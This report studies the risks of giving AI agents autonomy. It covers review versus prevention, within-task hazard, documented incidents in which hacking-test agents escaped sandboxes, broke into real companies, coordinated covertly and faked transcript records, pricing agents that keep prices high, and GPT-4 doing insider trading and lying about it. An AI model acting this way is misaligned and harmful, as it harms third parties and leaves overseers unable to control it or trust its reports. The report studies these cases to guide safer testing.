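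In the simulation earlier in the same chapter, by contrast, a reviewer who looks at a harmful action blocks it with probability 0.9, and more review does reduce the number of irreversible losses. Nagaraj and Lee concede in their limitations that if review can block the action with probability *q*, the theorem's lower bound is multiplied by 1 − *q*, and review can partly replace prevention.

The theorem holds whenever the assumption does. For example, if a transfer settles within seconds and staff don't read the log until Friday, hiring more people to read it won't save any of the money. The bank must therefore prevent the agent from making such a transfer.

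Review that comes before the action can replace prevention, but only if it is nearly perfect. The irreversible losses all fall in the worst 1% of episodes, so blocking a given share of them cuts their contribution to the expected shortfall by the same share. The simulation's review blocks 90%, which leaves about $14,800. To get that down to $2,500, review would have to stop 98.3% of the transfers, and slightly more once recoverable losses count toward the $2,500.

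Limited reviewer capacity makes that harder, because the simulated reviewers look at the most suspicious actions first and run out of time when many arrive at once. Even at the model's maximum level of review, about 0.066% of episodes end in an irreversible loss that nobody blocked. That is about 660 losses a year for a firm with a million episodes a year. A firm with a thousand would see about two every three years, which it might reasonably accept if the sums were small.

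Part of the disagreement is about words. Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to include sending an irreversible payment down a separate path, with its own authorisation, that the agent cannot use. If a person gives that authorisation, most banks would call it an approval, and that person will sometimes approve a bad payment. Prevention gives the complete protection stated in the theorem only if the agent has no way to cause the payment, through a person or otherwise.

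### Better models and longer tasks

These examples all hold the ordinary hazard fixed. The main objection to them is that models improve, and a better model may make fewer harmful choices per step. Its owner could then extend the task without adding risk.

When the probability of a harmful action is small, it is close to *h* × *T*, the hazard per step times the number of steps. A new model given a longer task therefore lowers the risk only if the hazard shrinks by a larger factor than the task grows. With a hazard of 0.001 and 10 steps, the probability is 1.0%. If a new model halves the hazard to 0.0005 and the owner extends the task to 40 steps, the probability doubles to 2.0%. For the risk to fall on a task four times as long, the hazard has to drop below 0.00025. At 0.0001, the probability over 40 steps would be 0.4%, less than half that of the 10-step task on the old model.

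The formula therefore does not show whether agents are becoming riskier over time, because both numbers are changing and nobody has measured the hazard across the industry. It is more useful to an owner who already has the new model. The hazard is then the same whether the owner grants 10 steps or 40, so granting 40 carries about four times the risk.

Improvement on ordinary work may also matter less than it seems. In the payment example, attacked episodes account for 88% of the expected harm, so halving the ordinary hazard from 0.004 to 0.002 lowers the total by only 6%, from $289 to $273 per episode. A better model therefore justifies a much longer task only if it also resists attacks better.

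The other weak point is the assumption that the hazard stays constant within a task. If it rises as the agent goes on, long tasks are riskier than the formula suggests. For the agent with a 4.7% chance of a harmful action over 12 steps, doubling the steps raises the chance to 9.2% if the hazard is constant. If the accumulated hazard grows with the 1.5th power of the task's length, the chance rises to 12.7%, and growth is then super-linear, as Nagaraj and Lee claim. With a power of 0.7, which means a falling hazard, it rises only to 7.5%. A rising hazard also favours shorter stretches between reviews, if each review returns the agent to its starting condition.

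Researchers have studied this question for task failure, but not for harm. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the chance of failing per minute falls as a task goes on.

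Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data behind that conclusion cannot support it. The data were a curve of success rates across tasks of different lengths, the kind METR uses for its time horizons. If half the tasks of every length are easy for the agent and half are hard, and the hazard is constant within each kind, the agent completes some of both kinds among short tasks but almost only the easy kind among long ones. The overall success rate therefore levels off, and the agent appears to fail less as it goes on. Zhao proves that the usual curves fit a constant, falling or rising hazard equally well.

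Running the same task more than once can help distinguish a constant hazard from a rising one. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard rises, the agent is less likely to succeed at the two-hour task, because the hazard is higher in the second hour. Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found signs of a rising hazard in all five frontier models in an older release of the data. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. The older result could also arise because human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent. Settling the question would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

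*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports an accelerating hazard and recommends planning for a lower success rate than simple compounding would predict. Its projections are hard to reconcile with that advice. They show success falling only from 42% at 8 steps to 24% at 100, whereas its reported average per-step reliability of 0.61 would leave about 2% after 8 steps if it applied to every case. A mixture of very reliable and very unreliable cases could produce such a slow decline, which is the same problem Zhao describes.

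To estimate *h*, an owner has to count harmful actions in trial runs on the agent's own work, because none of these success rates measures harm. A payment agent that gives up on a confusing invoice fails the task but harms nobody, while one that clears the whole batch by paying a fraudster may be recorded as a success.

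## Testing security agents for strategies nobody anticipated

An owner who counts harmful actions in trial runs has to recognise them first. That is hardest when an agent reaches its goal by a route that nobody had listed as a danger. The best-documented cases involve security agents. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their hacking tests had targeted real organisations outside the test without being told to.

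### How an agent arrives at a route its designers missed

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The program often scores only the outcome. If an agent happens to find a method that the designers did not think to block, and the outcome looks right, training reinforces that method too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

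OpenAI gives two examples in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in (August 2026). One training task asked an agent to recreate a software library while seeing only how the original responded to inputs. The agent found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it, and earned a positive reward. Another task asked for a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time from there. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during part of the training of the model that later led the break-in.

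Neither agent needed a hostile aim. The second followed its instruction, but used a method its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. OpenAI admits that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable methods is hard to draw in training, because a hidden shortcut is sometimes what a developer wants.

AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that lies outside the task or breaks its rules. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. An owner therefore learns little by asking an agent how it got its result.

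Security agents are more likely to use unanticipated strategies because their work requires finding ways in that others have overlooked. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking ability, the agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The exercise usually doesn't specify a method. Searching for gaps is part of a security agent's job as long as it stays within the exercise, whereas a payment agent searching for gaps in its own controls is a sign that something has gone wrong. But the skill that finds a flaw in the target can also find one in the test itself.

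Tasks that cannot be solved as intended push agents further toward unanticipated strategies. The July break-in began in ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

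The gap between 22% and 30 to 40% is suspicious. OpenAI's version of the test accepted any correct flag, however the agent obtained it, so some tasks counted as solved may be impossible ones on which an agent cheated. The designers' estimate may also be too high.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents on 7 July. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells with more safeguards.

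The agents shared one internal service that supplied them with software packages. They used it to leave each other notes, and later exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to controlling several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

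Nearly all the agents that knew of the attack took part in it. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

OpenAI and METR give different motives for the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks and tried to cheat by finding them. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. They did not submit these flags because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check, in which a model would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. METR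 believes they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that check worked. OpenAI had never installed the check, so the agents could have scored full marks without leaving the sandbox.

METR's reading explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. If it is right, the problem is also harder to fix. A developer can keep answers off the internet, but agents may still look for information about a safeguard that does not exist. The evidence has limits, however. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to review them. METR caught these agents making errors and uncritically adopting the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing.

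Reward hacking alone does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, such as disabling their own target to see what would replace it, so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which agents delegate work to each other through an official tool. Signs of this cooperation had appeared in May, when an agent in training left a note in the package service asking whether anyone had a file it needed, and others soon did the same. The research model trained while this was possible.

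OpenAI later measured unauthorised communication over one of that model's training runs. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. A developer who tracked only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

The agents also interfered with the evidence. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a false command or output. All the cases METR found were small trials of the technique. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after it was written. But a log that accurately stores a faked output still misleads its readers. Anyone who tests a capable security agent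 needs a second record that the agent cannot alter, such as a log of the network traffic leaving the sandbox.

### Claude models inside three companies

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

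All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Irregular. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but it actually had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

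Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because Claude had good reason to believe that what it found was part of the exercise. That reasoning is persuasive for the early part of each run but less so for the later part. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but continued. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the calendar showed 2026, and never reconsidered. Only the research model stopped after recognising a real target, and Anthropic thinks it should have stopped sooner.

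Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic's total covers every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the company does not report how many of those runs had an open connection, so this rate is not the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack someone.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI also had the developers' classifiers switched off. It tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs (about 8%).

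That average combines very different rates across models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The behaviour appeared in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), in 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and in none of the 44 with the other five models. The absence of cases in those 44 runs is weak evidence that the five models are safe, because a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce none.

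In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

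AISI stresses that no agent escaped from its sandbox. The connection was open, and the agents used it in a way AISI had not foreseen. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but set no rules for using the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. That mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

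The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the behaviour starts than ten separate discoveries would be.

### What the tests left open

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Anthropic, three organisations | AISI, open-internet runs |
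|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | No direct internet; agents broke out through a shared service | Internet on by mistake; prompt denied it | Internet on by design |
| Safeguards off | Classifiers, production prompts, automatic review | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Classifiers |
| Agents or runs | Tens of thousands launched; about 700 in the attack | 141,006 runs reviewed; 6 with a breach | 122 runs; 10 with unsanctioned actions |
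| Duration | Attack from 11 to 13 July; many agents ran for days | Earliest incident in April; discovery in July | 25 to 28 July |
| Faulty set-up | Flaws in the shared service; impossible tasks | Misconfigured network | Errors in some prompts; sandbox held |

The table cannot show which row accounts for the harm, because the three cases differ in nearly every row as well as in their models and tasks. The cases do show that agents with a great deal of freedom sometimes use it in ways nobody expected. To learn whether restricting them would have prevented the harm, someone would have had to run the same agents with less freedom.

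Two OpenAI results come closer, because each compares agents on the same kind of task under different conditions. In one, ExploitGym agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A larger budget lets an agent work longer without supervision, so this is some evidence that longer unsupervised stretches raise the risk.

However, taking more steps raises the chance of at least one harmful action even if the risk at each step stays the same. The message board also grew busier and more dangerous over the week, so agents that kept running encountered more temptation than those that stopped early. OpenAI had chosen the budgets to measure how capable the models were, and the result cannot show whether the risk at each step rose or the agents just had more steps in which to cause harm.

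The other comparison varies the instructions and software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. For the same model, the rate could drop to less than a hundredth when OpenAI replaced its usual research set-up with the system prompt and harness that its customers use. This result is preliminary, and "could drop" may describe the best case. Because the prompt and harness changed together, the result does not show how much a plain instruction to stay within bounds would achieve by itself.

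Anthropic and AISI both suspect that clearer rules about scope would have helped. However, the ExploitGym agents were clearly instructed to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, and many of them still spent days trying to get around that rule.

### Why comparing models does not settle the question

In a fully simulated test published in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

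This finding comes from comparing different models, so it is relevant to whether agents are becoming riskier over time. It does not show what an owner would gain by giving Astra less autonomy.

In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra misbehaved less than Sol. Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks, published *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The article sets findings like AISI's beside OpenAI's launch figures, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

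The results can both be true, because a model trained to respect the boundaries its developers know how to test may still cross one that appears in a different form. OpenAI cautions in the same document that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. An owner whose agent scored 0% on somebody else's test therefore still has reason to test it on its own work.

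An agent's skill matters most when a person wants the harm. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the users set the attack as the AI system's goal, so the case reveals little about unanticipated strategies, but it does show why growing skill is a separate concern. AISI measures that skill with a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts and was only the second model to finish. OpenAI has since released both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

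### Do tests without safeguards exaggerate the danger?

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted in his report on AISI's incident that the models had their safety filters turned off. Agents in ordinary use normally keep these filters on, so the tests may overstate the danger. The developers make a similar argument. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. OpenAI tested its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect, on a sample of the July transcripts. The reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

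The objection is right about rates. Some of OpenAI's agents had reasoning budgets far beyond what its customers can buy, and thousands of them worked side by side on tasks, many of which were impossible. AISI's 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a bank's security agent will attack third parties. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

But a test with the safeguards off is also a deployment if it can reach the outside world, and this one did harm outside the test. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers, took real credentials and read real data, and the organisations affected had not agreed to any of it.

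Some security teams will also turn the safeguards off. OpenAI advises companies to have their own agents attack their systems continuously to find weaknesses before an intruder does. A classifier that blocks hacking would interfere with this work. An agent that a company allows to attack its own network may be more like the agents in these tests than like an ordinary chatbot.

Tests can overstate or understate the danger an agent poses. Claude went further than it might have otherwise because it thought real companies were part of the test. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its results for Astra.

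### Changing one thing at a time

To measure what autonomy adds, a tester has to keep the model and the task the same and change one part of the grant. A security team could do this on a simulated company network and a simulated outside world, with a code-sharing site, a few other companies and some staff who answer messages. The agent's task would be to find a way into one server, and each of the four things an owner can grant would have a restricted version and a freer one.

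| Part of the grant | Restricted version | Freer version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between reviews | A person reviews the work every 20 tool calls | A person sees only the finished result |
| Permissions | The target network only | The target network and the imitation internet |
| Irreversible actions | Can draft code and messages | Can publish and send them |
| Freedom of method | A list of allowed systems and methods | The goal alone |

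The team would start with every part restricted and free one at a time. If the team changes only how long the agent can go without review, and unsanctioned actions increase, the longer stretches are the cause. But changing one part at a time can miss a harmful combination. The Hugging Face attack needed both long runs and a service that the agents shared, and either alone might have been harmless. After the single changes, it makes sense to test freeing pairs of parts that will both be free when the agent is at work.

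Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach in *Propensity Inference* to study why models do things their users have not authorised. They varied 12 features of the environment across 11 test environments and 23 models, and estimated how much each feature changed the behaviour. Half of the features were strategic, meaning roughly that they affected what a model could gain by misbehaving. Strategic and non-strategic features contributed about equally, so a team that varies only the incentives could miss much of what drives the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also guarded against circular analysis, in which researchers select a feature because it seemed to matter in some data and then use the same data to confirm that it does.

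To find strategies that nobody anticipated, the team can write down what is in scope and record every action outside it. A list of forbidden actions would leave these strategies out. AISI meant the edge of its simulated network to be the boundary, but it did not tell the agents how this applied to the internet or check for crossings while they worked. Its security staff noticed the problem through general monitoring of network traffic.

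The team should count attempts separately from completed actions. Otherwise a tighter permission will appear to improve the agent's behaviour when it has only made the attempts fail. The team should also wipe the environment between runs, so that no agent can find notes or accounts from an earlier run, and check that each task has a permitted solution. A few deliberately impossible tasks are still worth including, with the same number in both versions, because agents will sometimes meet such tasks at work.

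Such a test needs many more runs than AISI's 122. Suppose unsanctioned actions occur in 8% of runs with the freer version and 4% with the restricted one. By the usual statistical standards, a team needs about 550 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the freer version's rate were one in 23,500, as in Anthropic's review, detecting a halving would take more than a million runs of each. To measure rare behaviour, a team has to make the test harsher than ordinary work, for example by including more impossible tasks, until the behaviour is common enough to count. The test then estimates how much a restriction reduces unsanctioned actions under pressure, but not how often they occur in daily use.

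## Testing trading, pricing and payment agents for strategies nobody anticipated

Security agents that strayed from their task left traces in network traffic, but a pricing agent that finds an unwelcome way to make money may leave nothing unusual except a good profit. Firms let software trade and set prices long before language models existed, so some of the evidence comes from older, simpler programs.

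### Two trading disasters that involved no new strategy

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These futures track the S&P 500 index of US shares. The program aimed to make its sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

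High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then traded them among themselves. That raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that the contract fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes and rose 6.4% over the next 23. It concludes that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. The fall spread to individual shares and briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

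An automatic mechanism at the exchange stopped the fall by pausing trading in the contract for five seconds. The selling program kept selling for about five more minutes as prices recovered. That afternoon, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year. According to the official summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), it combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010, the same number took 20 minutes. The two sales come close to showing one task at two levels of autonomy, but the market was already under stress in May 2010, so the program alone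 does not explain the difference in outcome.

The broker Knight Capital had a different kind of failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it to an update of the software that sent customers' orders to the market. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the switch that had once turned it on. Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, so the old function no longer stopped once an order had been filled.

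The router received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions of orders in response. In 45 minutes it traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw the positions growing, but the screen they were watching could not block orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too.

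Both cases show how much harm software can do before people understand what is happening, and the same is true of agents. But neither program devised its own strategy. The fund's program followed an instruction that left out the price, and Knight's router ran code that the firm's staff had forgotten. A careful reader of either program could have predicted its behavior. People cannot predict the behavior of a program that learns, or of a language model, as reliably by reading its instructions.

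### How software can keep prices high without being told to

Economists have long known that competitors can keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price and $6 a day at the competitive price, where neither gains by changing its own price alone. A shop that undercuts the other earns $15 for one day. Both then drop to the competitive price and earn $6 a day. Undercutting therefore gains the shop $5 once and costs it $4 on every later day.

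Whether that is worth it depends on how much a shop values the future. If a dollar tomorrow is worth *δ* dollars today, the later losses are worth 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. When *δ* is above 5/9, or about 0.56, these losses outweigh the $5 gain and the shop keeps its price high. Below that, it cuts its price. Keeping prices high also requires the shops to see each other's prices, because a shop can't respond to a cut it doesn't detect.

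Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that software can learn this behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price it could charge in each situation, such as each combination of last period's prices. After every period it moves the score of the price it charged towards

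profit just earned + *δ* × best score available in the new situation

The program chooses many prices at random at first and later relies more on the scores. The second term lets it learn that a price cut raises profit now but leads to a worse situation later. Two such programs settled on prices above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the other responded with cuts that faded over several periods, although nobody had programmed either of them to retaliate.

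Prices fall when the programs give the future less weight, and other researchers found that prices are also sensitive to how the programs explore. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where both firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB ended near the competitive price. UCB playing against itself stayed close to the highest price allowed. Q-learning was not among the seven, so the results do not contradict Calvano and colleagues, but they show that learning software has no general tendency to keep prices high.

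Slow learning also limits the danger. In the same experiments, pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price. For a shop that changed its price every hour, that would be 68 years. A smarter competitor can exploit such programs while they are still learning in the market.

### Traders that learn to hold back

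Investors in a financial market can keep their trades small to protect a shared profit, much as sellers can keep their prices high. An investor who knows that a share is worth more than its price profits by buying it, but each purchase pushes the price up and reveals some of what the investor knows. If several informed investors all buy cautiously, the price stays too low for longer and they share a larger profit.

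Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, using traders that learned by trial and error. The traders could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they earned more than competition would have allowed. Dou and colleagues identify two separate causes.

One resembles the retaliation between shops. Each trader holds back as long as the price behaves normally. An unusually large price movement suggests that someone has traded aggressively, so the others do the same for a while, which eliminates everyone's extra profit. This works only in markets where many investors do not respond to information and random trading is low. If random trades move the price a lot, traders cannot tell a rival's aggression from chance, and the threat of retaliation stops working.

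The extra profits persist in noisy markets for another reason, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A large trade sometimes loses heavily through bad luck. The program then lowers its score for large trades and seldom tries them again, so it never discovers that they would have been profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade cautiously and benefit from one another's caution. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, labels the retaliation "artificial intelligence" and the learning error "artificial stupidity". Programs that kept retesting dropped strategies should make this error less often, though the extra trials would cost them money.

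A tester who looked only for retaliation would miss over-pruning, which involves no punishment. Both make prices less informative and make it harder for other investors to trade. In follow-up simulations that Goldstein describes, programs able to plan ahead bought together until they had created a bubble, then sold together, causing a crash-like fall.

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), Aaron Brown objects to calling any of this "collusion" because the word implies a secret agreement, and the simulated traders had neither an agreement nor an intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning, and Bichler and colleagues avoid the term for a similar reason. But the choice of word doesn't change how much a buyer loses by paying too much. It matters more in court, where US competition law generally requires proof of an agreement.

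### Language models set high prices quickly

Language models do not need the long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents competing products to price for 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or that the competitor was also software.

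Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that profit was the goal, and the other stated that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions but considerably higher with the first, which brought total profits close to those of a monopolist. Agents given the first version could already state that lower prices sell more, and did so all 20 times they were asked.

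In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions, and the agents again charged more than the competitive price. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92, and the agents charged 1.79 on average. Fish and colleagues describe this as about halfway between the two, but it is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The median price, 1.72, is closer to halfway.

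To find out why the agents avoided price cuts, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which shows that such notes influence prices. However, only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans contained the words "price war" or "pricing war", so concern about price wars is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

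Such cooperation can take forms other than high prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several products to sell and ended up dividing the market between them.

### Which part of the grant matters

Fish and colleagues varied the instructions in their experiments, but every agent set its own prices without approval. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) changed more of the conditions, one at a time. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. The researchers told "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long horizon and "short-sighted" agents to maximise it over a short one.

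| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

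The row on market data is the closest to a test of permissions. When the two agents differed in how much they could see of competitors' past prices, the price increase dropped from 22% to 7%. An owner could therefore reduce this risk by restricting what an agent can read, without adding human review. However, an agent that cannot see the market is also worse at ordinary pricing.

Prices rose further with a third seller and fell below the two-seller level only with a fourth. Counting rivals may therefore understate how exposed a market with a few sellers is.

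Keppo and colleagues and Fish and colleagues got different results for impatient pricing agents. In Keppo's experiments, short-sighted agents priced competitively. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689), and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Fish's instruction was much weaker, since it still asked for profits over many periods, and the models also differed. An owner who wants to change an agent's behaviour through its instructions therefore has to test the exact wording with the exact model.

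How an owner connects the model to the market also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues compared agents that set a price every period, after reading the full price history, with agents that wrote a pricing plan every 25 periods from a summary of their results. The plan gave a probability for each possible price, and simple software then drew prices from it. Two agents that set a price every period kept prices high even when they sold identical goods, while two that wrote plans moved towards the competitive price.

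The agent that acted alone for longer between decisions was therefore less harmful. This shows that the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to this risk, though it doesn't show that longer intervals are safer, because the two set-ups also differed in what the agents saw and how they expressed a price. When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, some agents set a high price for the competitor to follow and then briefly undercut it to take the customers.

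The owner of a pricing agent has little reason to notice any of this. In the formula for expected harm, a misdirected payment is a loss to the bank, but an inflated price is a loss to the seller's customers and a gain to the seller. A test therefore needs a benchmark other than profit. In a simulated market, the tester can calculate the competitive price, run the agent against a copy of itself, a different model and a simple rule, and measure how far prices exceed the competitive level. The same test can vary the agent's access to competitors' prices. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

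### Agents that break a rule for profit

In 2023, researchers at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-4 an opportunity to make money illegally. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn describe the experiment in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 managed a simulated share portfolio for a company that was doing badly, and GPT-4's manager demanded better results. A colleague then told it about an unannounced merger. Its instructions had made clear that the company disapproved of insider trading.

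GPT-4 made the illegal trade in about three-quarters of runs, and in most of those it gave the manager a different reason for the trade. It made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or strengthened the instructions against illegal trading. They did not vary its autonomy; it could always place the trade without approval. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. The design is still useful because a tester can change the rule, the temptation and the pressure separately.

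A payment agent can face a similar choice. Suppose the books close in an hour, one invoice has a new account number, and the supplier does not answer requests to confirm it. A tester could run this case with and without the deadline, and with and without a manager's message about late payments, to measure how much pressure increases the number of attempts to pay the unconfirmed account. Repeating all four versions with an approval step before payment would show how many of those attempts the approver stops.

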